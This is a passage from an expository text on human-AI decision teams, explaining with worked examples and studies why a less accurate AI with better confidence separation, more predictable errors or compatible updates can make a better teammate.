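A careful person can also fail to benefit because she doesn't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who knows how her predictions relate to the AI's but not how closely the AI's predictions track the truth. If she knew both, she could gain from any AI that adds to her own evidence. She can still guarantee a gain without knowing this when the AI's predictions are at least somewhat correlated with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee requires a better AI or a worse forecaster. They found positively correlated errors between people and language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Prompting the models to look for factors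 that others missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

**The person's payoff differs from the team's.** Suppose the penalty for an error is 9 for the employer but only 1 for the worker, and λ is 0.5. The worker then accepts every answer from M1, and team utility is −1.00, the same as for the person who underestimated the penalty. With the noisy version of M1, which is right 70% of the time, she solves every case herself, and team utility rises to 0.50. The noisy model is the better teammate even though it is less informative in Blackwell's sense. The theorem fails because the employer's payoff is no longer convex in the AI's reliability. It drops from 0.50 to −1.50 at the point where the worker starts accepting answers.

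Xu analyzes this conflict in a setting where an organization designs an algorithm and then either acts on its prediction or leaves the decision to an employee with private information. One motivating example is a child protection service in Pennsylvania, where a social worker who finds investigations burdensome might open too few of them. Xu shows that the organization can sometimes do better than using the most informative algorithm by choosing one that is as informative as possible about one outcome but withholds some information about the other.

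The tendency to check an AI less as it becomes more accurate doesn't need a separate explanation. An ideal user would check less only when the time saved was worth more than the extra errors. If checking less leaves the team worse off overall, the user has either overestimated the AI or borne too few of the consequences of its mistakes.

### Can a better display replace a less accurate model?

Although no real model reports true probabilities, the result about the ideal model suggests trying to improve how an accurate model shows its confidence before replacing it with a less accurate one. With the labels described above, M1 earns 0.70 at λ = 0.5, the same as M2. At λ = 0.9, M1 earns 0.60 and M2 earns 0.50. M2 can't be better at any value of λ, because it is statistically equivalent to the labeled M1 with its answers in the weak half replaced by coin tosses.

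In simulations by Bansal and colleagues, a neural network was right on practically every case of a synthetic test, but the team's utility was 0.989 out of a maximum of 1. It fell short because the network had low confidence in some right answers, and the simulated person solved those cases. Retraining the network for team utility raised it to 0.995 with no loss of accuracy.

This remedy works only if something distinguishes M1's reliable answers from its unreliable ones. If M1 is right 80% of the time in every group of cases that anyone can identify, no display will help, and M2 has information that M1 can't supply. The person also has to read the display correctly. The skeptical user above did worse with labels than without them.

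### Measuring a team against an ideal user

When a team does badly with an AI, the AI may have provided too little information, or the person may have used it poorly. We can separate these causes by comparing the person with an ideal user. At λ = 0.5, an ideal user gains 0.10 per case by switching from M1 to M2. A person who ignores M2's labels loses 0.15 per case from the switch, because she gets 0.25 less from M2 than an ideal user would.

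*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to experiments in which people choose between their own answer and the AI's. The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. The benchmark is the score of an ideal user who uses all the information available at the time to pick the better source for each case. The paper splits the gap between people's actual score and the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from accepting the AI's answers too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from accepting them in the wrong cases, and is the gap between people's actual score and that of an ideal user who accepts the AI's answers equally often.

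They used the method to reanalyze an experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI's advice. The teams had done better than either the people or the AI alone, but the reanalysis showed that they had achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Participants followed the AI too often, as the experimenters had suspected, but this explained very little of the shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would have done little good. The estimate of the possible improvement was probably too high, because it assumed that an ideal user would already know the patterns in the experimental data, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion.

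Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much an ideal user could learn from a set of predictions or decisions. They applied this measure to judgments by 5,524 people on whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and the people's own judgments contained about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so they lost more than half of the information in those predictions.

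They also tested whether this measure can identify the better of two equally accurate models. In an experiment, 421 participants estimated house prices from six features, two of which the experimenters had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people understood. Their average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5%, but the experimenters had designed the six-feature AI to add more information to people's own guesses, and it added more than twice as much. It reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other AI, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap grew only when the display highlighted the features on which the AI had most to add, with reductions of 6.9 and 5.3 points.

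## Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

If M1 printed "80% confident" next to every answer, the figure would be correct on average, but it would not help the person decide which answers to accept. She needs confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and calibration does not guarantee that.

### Why calibration is not enough

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates the difference with two hypothetical language models. One states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. The other is right only 80% of the time. It states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, because the answers it gives with 60% confidence are never right.

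Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on her own and goes with whichever answer, hers or the model's, seems more likely to be right. She accepts every answer from the calibrated model, so the team is 90% accurate. From the other model she accepts only the answers given with 95% confidence, all of which are right, and she answers the remaining 20% of cases herself. That team's accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 94%, so the less accurate and worse calibrated model is the better teammate.

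A calibrated model can be anything from useless to ideal, depending on how cases are grouped. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) define a model as calibrated if, within each group, its stated probability matches how often the answer is right. If all cases form one group, a model can meet this definition by reporting the overall average every time. If every distinguishable case is its own group, the model has to report the true probability for each one.

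Developers can often repair calibration after training by relabeling the confidence figures, for example by changing "60%" to "0%" in Cacioli's second model. Relabeling that keeps the figures in order cannot improve confidence separation, because the answers keep the same ranking. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), a user will misread a poorly calibrated model's confidence, but she can learn nothing from confidence that has no separation.

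The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from the AI has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if the confidence is useless and 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one. M1 has an AUC of 0.50, and M2, with its labels, has an AUC of about 0.78.

Machine learning papers more often use "AUC" for the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a positive case than to a negative one. That number can differ widely from the AUC used here. Suppose a classifier gives half of all patients a 90% risk of illness and the other half 10%, and both figures are correct. Its AUC in the usual sense is 0.90, because it ranks most sick patients above most healthy ones. But its "sick" and "healthy" answers are equally likely to be right, at 90%, so its AUC in the sense used here is 0.50.

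Even the right kind of AUC does not determine which AI is the better teammate, because that also depends on the person's acceptance threshold. Suppose two AIs are each right in 80 of 100 cases. The first marks 10 answers as doubtful, and all 10 are wrong. The second marks 40 answers as certain, and all 40 are right. Both have an AUC of 0.75. A person with a threshold of 0.95 can use the second AI's 40 certain answers but nothing from the first, because its unmarked answers are only 89% reliable. If her threshold is 0.60, the first AI is better, because she can reject its 10 doubtful answers, while she would accept all 100 answers from the second.

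### How accuracy and separation combine

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, worked out how much separation is worth relative to accuracy. Their model is the accept-or-solve model with a solving cost of zero, so the person's acceptance threshold is her own accuracy, a.

The AI has standalone accuracy s. Its confidence follows one bell curve when it is right and another when it is wrong. (Li and Steyvers draw the curves on the log-odds scale, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), because confidence itself can't go below 0 or above 1.) The curves have the same width, and their centers are d standard deviations apart. The larger d is, the less they overlap, and

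AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its center.

The higher the AI's confidence, the more likely its answer is to be right. Li and Steyvers call the level of confidence at which that probability reaches a the switch point. Bayes' law puts the switch point [logit(a) − logit(s)]/d standard deviations above the midpoint between the two centers. The curve for right answers has its center d/2 above the midpoint, so the switch point's position relative to that center is

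k = [logit(a) − logit(s)]/d − d/2.

The person rejects a share Φ(k) of the AI's right answers and a share Φ(k + d) of its wrong ones. Adding the right answers she accepts to the cases she gets right herself gives

team accuracy = s[1 − Φ(k)] + a[sΦ(k) + (1 − s)Φ(k + d)].

A person who is right 70% of the time might have to choose between an AI with good separation that is no more accurate than she is and a more accurate AI with poor separation.

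| | AI with accuracy 0.70 and AUC 0.90 | AI with accuracy 0.80 and AUC 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the curves (d) | 1.81 | 0.36 |
| Right answers she rejects | 18% | 5% |
| Wrong answers she rejects | 82% | 9% |
| Share of all answers she accepts | 63% | 94% |
| Accuracy of the answers she accepts | 91% | 81% |
| Team accuracy | 0.833 | 0.802 |

The less accurate AI is the better teammate by 3 points because its confidence lets her catch most of its errors. With it, she answers 37% of the cases herself instead of 6%, but the model doesn't include this effort. If effort is included and the error penalty is 1, the more accurate AI becomes the better teammate once the solving cost λ exceeds about 0.2.

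Li and Steyvers extend the formula to people whose confidence varies from case to case, and inversions occur there too. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), they compared the extended formula with data from people and image classifiers who had labeled the same distorted images. They simulated 4,000 pairs of one person and one classifier, and for each image they used the answer of whichever was more reliable at its stated confidence. The pairs' accuracy correlated at 0.92 with the formula's predictions. This supports the formula's assumptions about confidence, but it doesn't show how people respond to advice, because nobody in these pairs received any.

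### When the person has little to add

Separation is useful only if the person can do better than the AI on the cases where she rejects its answer. With perfect separation, she accepts all the AI's right answers, which are a share s of all cases, and gets a share a of the remaining cases right. The team's accuracy is then s + (1 − s)a, so separation can add at most (1 − s)a to the AI's accuracy. This limit is low if the AI is rarely wrong or if the person rarely gets the remaining cases right.

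If she is only guessing, an inversion is impossible as long as the AI always gives the most probable answer given its evidence. On a question with four options, that answer has at least a 25% chance of being right, so it is at least as good as a guess. She then has no reason to reject any answer, however low the AI's confidence, and the more accurate AI always makes the better team.

Li and Steyvers also report no inversions when the person is at chance, but their example is a person who is right 1% of the time, which is far worse than guessing on most tasks. For a person who is right 50% of the time, their formula still produces inversions. An AI with an accuracy of 0.70 and an AUC of 0.99 gives a team accuracy of 0.828, compared with 0.75 for an AI with an accuracy of 0.75 and an AUC of 0.50. This happens because the bell curves allow an AI to give answers with confidence scores so low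 that they are almost certainly wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a sensible AI would give the opposite answer.

### The dot-counting experiment

Li and Steyvers then tested for an inversion with 110 participants in the United States. Each participant did 100 trials with one of five AIs. In each trial, they watched a three-second animation of moving dots in four colors, picked the color with the most dots, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own, and learned the right answer.

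| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The last column shows what the simple formula predicts from each group's accuracy before advice. The AI with an accuracy of 0.55 was no better at the task than the people it advised, but they gained 21 points from it. They ended up more accurate than the people who worked with the first three AIs, and all three differences were statistically significant. The two AIs with an AUC of 0.99 gave the same result despite the 11-point gap in their accuracy. The formula predicts a difference of about 4 points between those two results, which an experiment with 21 to 23 people per AI could easily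 miss.

This is direct evidence that better confidence can cause an inversion, but the conditions were favorable. The experimenters generated the AI's confidence artificially and made it better than a real model's could normally be. With four colors to choose from, an AI that always picks the most probable one can't have an AUC above about 0.86 if its accuracy is 0.55. It would reach that limit by being certain of 40% of its answers and guessing the rest. A person who is right 57% of the time would reach an accuracy of about 0.74 with such an AI. That would still beat the results for the AIs with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.76, and roughly match the result for the AI with an AUC of 0.89.

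The feedback also helped, because it let participants quickly learn how far to trust the AI's confidence. A user who learns the right answer late or never would have to take that confidence on faith. And counting dots requires no expertise, so the result may not carry over to professionals with strong opinions of their own.

### Accuracy and separation in current models

A less accurate model can be the better teammate in this way only if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than the more accurate model's does. Such models are exceptions, because more accurate models usually also have more informative confidence. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC across 102 variants of open language models on a reading comprehension test, and a correlation of 0.90 across 20 variants of image classifiers.

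Some small models are exceptions. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli tested four open models on 5,000 trivia questions and measured their confidence by the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers. One test was selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. Gemma 2 was right on 62.7% of all questions and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 on 58.4%. When each model was scored only on the half of its own answers it was most confident in, Llama was right on 82.8% and Gemma on 80.1%. A person who accepted that half from either model and answered the other questions herself would do better with Llama, the less accurate model.

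That gap is too small to rely on, because the automatic scoring still marks some right answers as wrong, and does so more often for some models than for others. An earlier version of the study reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. After Cacioli corrected the scoring, the rank correlation between accuracy and how informative confidence was came to −0.80 on the trivia questions and zero on a second set of questions. Both figures come from only four models, so they are weak evidence about models in general.

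For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli tested 33 models that were current in March and April 2026. Each answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU and stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 95%, and AUC from 0.50 to 0.81. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash tied for the highest accuracy, but Opus had an AUC of 0.81 and Gemini 0.73. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not learn that Opus was better at signaling its errors.

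At this level of accuracy, the difference has only a small effect on the team. For a person who is right 90% of the time, Li and Steyvers's formula gives a team accuracy of 96.2% with Opus and 95.7% with Gemini. Choosing Opus would avoid about one error in seven. That is worthwhile if errors are very serious, but a slightly more accurate model would achieve the same.

A rise in AUC can also have different causes. Google's Gemma 4 31B has a much higher AUC than Gemma 3 27B (0.77 against 0.57), mainly because it no longer makes most of the older model's confident mistakes. Its confidence still averaged 91% on the questions that only it got wrong. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7, accuracy hardly changed (about 94% to 95%), but AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.79. Opus 4.7 was less confident about the errors it still made, and its confidence averaged 72% on its new errors. Someone who relies on low confidence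 as a warning benefits more from the change in Opus, although Gemma's improvement removed far more errors.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1-nano but had a lower AUC (0.79 versus 0.87). The comparison covers only 108 questions per model. GPT-5.5 answered all of them correctly, so its AUC could not be calculated.

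A model's AUC on one test is a poor guide to its AUC on another. In the *Atlas*, separation was best on applied professional subjects such as law and medicine, with an average AUC of 0.75, and worst on formal reasoning and natural science, at about 0.66. Cacioli had also tested 20 of the 33 models by asking them to keep or withdraw each answer, and their AUCs on that test had no correlation with their AUCs for stated confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that separation depends on the task, the subject and the method, and adds that models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words.

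Developers can also directly train a model's confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a method that raised AUC to about 0.75 for models of every size tested.

### When worse calibration helps

So far we have assumed that the person makes the best use of the AI's confidence. If she doesn't, deliberately misstated confidence can work better. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to judge the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic and whether a person had a high income. The participants then received advice that was more accurate than their own answers, but they changed their response only about half the time.

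Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model of how people respond to advice and used it to find the confidence figures that would lead to the most accurate final answers. These figures overstated the AI's confidence, so that even its least certain advice looked fairly reliable. The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to see either the original or the overstated figures. The overstated figures led to larger gains in accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a further test in the United Kingdom, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities.

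The change did not alter the AI's answers or their ranking by confidence, so its accuracy and AUC stayed the same and only its calibration got worse. It helped because people had given good advice too little weight. It would help the skeptical user of M1 in the same way, because she reads every reliability figure as halfway between the stated value and 50%. If the labels were 100% and 80% instead of 95% and 65%, she would read them as 75% and 65%. Both exceed her 60% threshold, so she would accept all the answers and earn 0.60 per case instead of 0.55.

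Vodrahalli and colleagues do not recommend using the method in practice, since it can mislead people. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, while people alone were right on 64% to 73%. Overstated confidence would do harm if the advice were worse than the person's own judgment. The participants also got no feedback on individual questions, and users who did might notice the overstatement and start to discount it.

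Better calibration can also fail to help when a formula combines the two answers. Nalisnick and colleagues analyze a method that adjusts the AI's probabilities using the person's answer and record of mistakes. The method assumes that, given the true answer, the person's judgment is unrelated to the AI's. If both are looking at the same image, the formula counts the shared evidence twice and produces overconfident probabilities, even when the AI's own probabilities were perfectly calibrated. Using people's labels for distorted images, they varied a classifier's calibration without changing its answers, and the best-calibrated version never gave the best team. In a simulation with skin lesions, it did give the best team when the AI saw only the image and the simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

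### Confidence that fits the person's own

The example of the doctor and her promising patients showed that using calibrated confidence well can require a rule no sensible person would discover. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence human-aligned if the outcome never becomes less likely when both the person and the AI become more confident in it. Their evidence that alignment helps is weak. It comes from the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People with advice did better than the AI alone only in the city photograph task, where alignment was closest, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

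In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea on 703 participants playing a card game. Players saw part of a pile of red and black cards and guessed the color of a card drawn from the whole pile. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. In the main groups, this confidence was perfectly calibrated, but the experimenters varied how well it fitted the player's impression of the pile. In the least aligned group, the cards players saw tended to understate the share of red in piles where that share was higher than the AI's confidence suggested.

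In rounds where their first guess was the worse bet, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the better color more often, by at least 15 percentage points. But those groups also saw different cards, so the players had different information too. A cleaner comparison kept the same kinds of piles and displays as in the least aligned group and changed only the AI's confidence, recalibrating it separately for each level of the player's own confidence. This improved the players' final choices by only about 2 points. The recalibration removed about two thirds of the average misalignment, so a better one might help more.

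Alignment may matter more for how quickly people learn to use an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers a person who learns the right answer after every decision. Suppose she distinguishes 4 levels of her own confidence and the AI reports one of 10. Without alignment, she may have to learn the best decision separately for all 40 combinations, but with perfect alignment she only has to learn one cutoff for the AI's confidence at each of her own 4 levels.

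The loss from learning is the total utility a person misses out on over T decisions compared with always following the best rule. With H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, this loss can grow at least as fast as √(HBT), whatever method the person uses. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps the loss within a constant multiple of √(HT log T), so extra levels of AI confidence no longer make the rule harder to learn.

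These results treat the person's confidence as fixed, but it can change as she works with the AI. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's stated confidence. This made most participants' self-assessment less accurate. When they became overconfident, they accepted the AI's correct advice less often and made more mistakes.

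## Errors that a person can predict

A doctor who has noticed that a classifier always fails on young patients with low blood pressure can ignore its advice on them and accept it on everyone else, even if the classifier doesn't report its confidence. Her knowledge of where it fails serves the same purpose as the labels that made M2 useful.

The error region is the set of cases in which the AI is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues represent it as a function that returns true when the AI's answer is right and false when it is wrong. The person's mental model is a second function, which returns true when she trusts the AI. If the two functions don't match, she accepts some wrong answers or rejects some right ones.

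A mismatch can arise because the person and the AI have different information. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his medication, a fact missing from his records, while the AI may use recent test results she hasn't seen. Errors that follow a strict pattern in the AI's data can then look random to her.

### What predictable errors are worth

Bansal and colleagues studied mental models with a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judges whether each object is defective, and the player can either accept its answer or press a "compute" button that always gives the right one. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents, and computing earns nothing, so accepting breaks even when Marvin is right 80% of the time. In the accept-or-solve model, a is 1, λ is a fifth of 1+β, and the acceptance threshold c is 0.80.

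Suppose Marvin is 80% accurate, always wrong about one category, such as small circles, and right about everything else. A player who knows this computes the answers for small circles and accepts Marvin's other answers, earning 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per case. A second AI is 90% accurate but errs at random. The player does best by accepting all its answers, which earns 0.90 × 4 − 0.10 × 16 = 2.0 cents per case. The second AI would need to be 96% accurate to match Marvin.

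The same comparison works for any threshold c. When the person foresees an error, she solves the case herself, and her expected loss from the effort and the risk of a mistake is (1+β)(1 − c). When she accepts an error, the loss is 1+β. An AI that errs at random therefore matches one that errs predictably in a share e of cases only if its own error rate is (1 − c)e. With e = 0.20, the AI that errs at random needs an accuracy of 88% at a threshold of 0.40, 96% at 0.80, and 99% at 0.95. Predictability matters most when errors are serious or the person can solve cases easily and well.

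All of this assumes that the player has already learned the category. If she hasn't, the first AI is worth nothing to her, because she earns zero on average whether she accepts everything from it or computes everything herself. She would then be better off with the second AI.

### Which error regions people can learn

Bansal and colleagues expected three properties to affect how easily people learn an error region. Parsimony is how simply the region can be described. "Young patients with low blood pressure" is more parsimonious than "young patients with low blood pressure and old patients with high blood pressure". Stochasticity is how loosely the errors follow the description. An AI that is wrong about nine in ten young patients with low blood pressure has more stochastic errors than one that is wrong about all of them. Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case.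 If each feature has two possible values, three features give 12 categories that combine two features, such as "small circles". Six features give 60, so a person has many more explanations to rule out.

For each condition, Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. They generated the correct labels at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

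Teams scored higher when one combination of two features described Marvin's errors than when two such combinations did. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. For a given number of features, however, teams did better when the combination had more conditions, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific.

The effect of stochasticity depended on whether Marvin also made errors outside the category. When Marvin was always right outside the category and wrong in 70% or 85% of the cases inside it, players improved over time, though more slowly than when Marvin was always wrong inside it. When Marvin was wrong in 85% of the cases inside the category and 15% of those outside it, players barely improved, and only about half of them chose the best action. The payoffs may partly explain this result, because accepting an answer that is right 85% of the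 time earns only 1 cent on average, so these players had much less to gain from learning the category.

Excluding the lowest scorers probably makes learning look easier than it was, since some of them may have been trying and failing to find the pattern. The exclusion matters less for comparing conditions, because the same rule applied to all of them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can lead to different team performance. They also advise developers that a slightly less accurate model may be better if its errors are less random. That advice is an inference, because these experiments varied the pattern of errors and did not compare a less accurate AI with a more accurate one.

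### The price of learning

One worker's record shows how a mental model develops. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles, but then lost more on small blue ones. The worker learned to override Marvin on those too. Only after another mistake on a small red circle did the worker begin overriding Marvin on all small circles, regardless of color. Most of the wrong decisions came in about the first 45 rounds.

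During learning, a player's mental model of Marvin's errors can be too narrow, like this worker's, or too broad, like that of a player who computes every small object. The narrow model is more dangerous in this game because accepting a wrong answer loses 16 cents, while computing a case that Marvin would have gotten right gives up only 4.

Learning time can decide which AI is the better teammate. Suppose a player needs 45 cases to learn the category and earns nothing on average until then. With the AI whose errors are predictable, the player earns 3.2 cents per case from the 46th case on. With the 90% accurate AI, the player earns 2.0 cents per case from the start, provided the player knows that its answers are worth accepting. Total earnings are equal after 120 cases, so the more accurate AI is better for someone who will use it for only 100.

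Rare errors take longer to learn. At 80% accuracy, 45 cases contain about nine errors. If a player needs nine errors to work out the pattern, she would need about 450 cases with an AI that is 98% accurate. She would also gain less, since avoiding its errors adds only 0.32 cents per case to what she would earn by accepting every recommendation. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a tool that records and summarizes past errors could help users cope with a more complex error region. A developer who already knows where the system fails could also tell users.

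### When an update changes the errors

A mental model can go out of date when the developer updates the AI. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examined this problem and how to reduce it. In a hypothetical example from the workshop version, a doctor has worked for a year with a system that is 95% accurate and has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but, without her knowing, makes errors on elderly patients.

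To test this, workers played 150 rounds of the Marvin game. Marvin was 80% accurate for the first 75 rounds, and then two groups received different updates that each raised its accuracy to 85%. The first update made no new errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it was now wrong only about small blue squares. The second update did make new errors. Teams with the first update scored higher than teams whose Marvin never changed, but teams with the second scored lower than those unchanged teams, because the workers had to learn a new set of cases in which Marvin was wrong.

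In the last comparison, Marvin was the better teammate without the update, even though it was 5 points less accurate. This advantage was temporary. Workers had to relearn Marvin's errors after the update, and scores stabilized again as they adjusted.

The payoffs show why the loss can be so large. Suppose the player has learned not to trust the AI on the 20% of objects where the old version always erred. In the worst case, the new version is right about all of those objects but errs on another 15%, where she has learned to trust the AI.

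| | No update | Update with no new errors | Update with only new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin's accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Cents per case if she keeps her old mental model | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Cents per case once she has learned the new errors | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With the worst update, she loses 3.0 cents per case until she learns the new errors and gains only 0.2 cents per case afterwards. If relearning takes 45 cases, she needs another 675 cases to make up the loss. With the update that makes no new errors, she loses nothing and starts to gain once she notices that Marvin is now right about some objects she used to compute.

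Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update by the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

A score of 1 means that the update makes no new errors. In the worst case above, the old version is right on 80% of the objects and both versions are right on 65%, so the score is 0.65/0.80, or 0.81. That seems high for an update that wipes out nearly all the player's earnings, so compatibility scores mean little without the error penalty. The measure also counts all new errors equally, although an error does no harm in a category where the person never trusted the old version.

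Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary training gives compatible updates, using classifiers trained on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They trained each classifier first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data always improved performance, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. For one type of classifier predicting deaths, the new version got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had gotten right. Most real updates change a model less than a 25-fold increase in data does, so these scores may be lower than usual.

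Developers can improve compatibility by training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. A larger penalty makes the new version more compatible. Bansal and colleagues found that the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, while high compatibility could reduce it a lot. They also tried training the new version to imitate the old one, but this pushes it to copy the old version's mistakes as well as its successes.

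The best penalty may depend on the user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the method to individual users and tried eight variants. In one set of results, which treated each of six groups of people as a single user, one variant improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 72% for one group and worsened it by 21% for another. Choosing a variant for each group improved the trade-off by between 4% and 61%.

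### When people guess where an AI will do well

A player in the Marvin game sees the same few kinds of object repeatedly, but a chatbot user may ask about tax law in the morning and a recipe in the evening. She can't learn the chatbot's errors separately for every kind of question, so she has to guess from the answers she has seen whether it will answer a new question correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this guess the human generalization function, which gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after she has seen its response to another.

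They show that people's guesses about a model's abilities can make a more accurate model less useful. Suppose model A answers only arithmetic questions correctly. Model B answers arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which people usually learn first. A user who sees A fail at calculus uses it only for arithmetic, so every answer she accepts is right. If she concludes from B's successes that it can handle all mathematics, she also accepts its wrong answers on single-variable calculus.

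If the three kinds of question are equally common, a third of the answers she accepts from B are wrong. The following figures use the payoffs from the first worked example, with β = 1, λ = 0.5 and a person who is always right when working alone.

| | Questions on which she accepts the answer | Team utility |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 0.50 |
| Model A | arithmetic | 0.67 |
| Model B, judged too broadly | all | 0.33 |
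| Model B, judged correctly | arithmetic and multivariable calculus | 0.83 |

Vafa and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their result covers any two models where the first is right on every question the second gets right, and neither is right or wrong about everything. People can always choose questions for each model in a way that makes the second more accurate on the questions it is given than the first is on its own. The proof doesn't show that people do choose questions this way. An ideal user, who knows what both models can do, would never be worse off with the first.

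Accuracy on the questions the user gives a model also differs from team utility, because it doesn't measure how many questions the model is useful on. If only 10% of the questions were single-variable calculus and 40% were arithmetic, B would be right on 90% of the questions the user gave it and A on 100%. The team would still do better with B, with a utility of 0.80 against 0.70, because B would save the user more work.

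To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including academic subjects, law and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. People didn't revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict these changes. It predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

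The researchers compared these predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. A higher score means people's beliefs better match the model's successes and failures. The scoring gives more weight to wrong answers as the user's acceptance threshold rises.

| Acceptance threshold | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
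| Alpaca (a much smaller model) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at a threshold of 50% and worst at 99%, where Alpaca scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. When a model is usually right, people come to expect it to succeed even on questions it will get wrong.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. The gap at 99% is only 0.013, and the score there depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, which for GPT-4 were probably a minority of the 500 pairs tested. The scores imply that people would have rated a wrong answer from either model as a little over 60% likely to be right, so a user with a 99% threshold would reject both. The beliefs were also BERT's predictions after a single answer, and nobody in the study used any of the models for a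 task.

All eight models are now several generations old. The general result doesn't depend on these models, but whether people overestimate a current one depends on where it fails and what its users have learned to expect.

### Uneven errors in current models

Current models make far fewer mistakes, but some of the remaining ones are still hard for people to foresee. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best result on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's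 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

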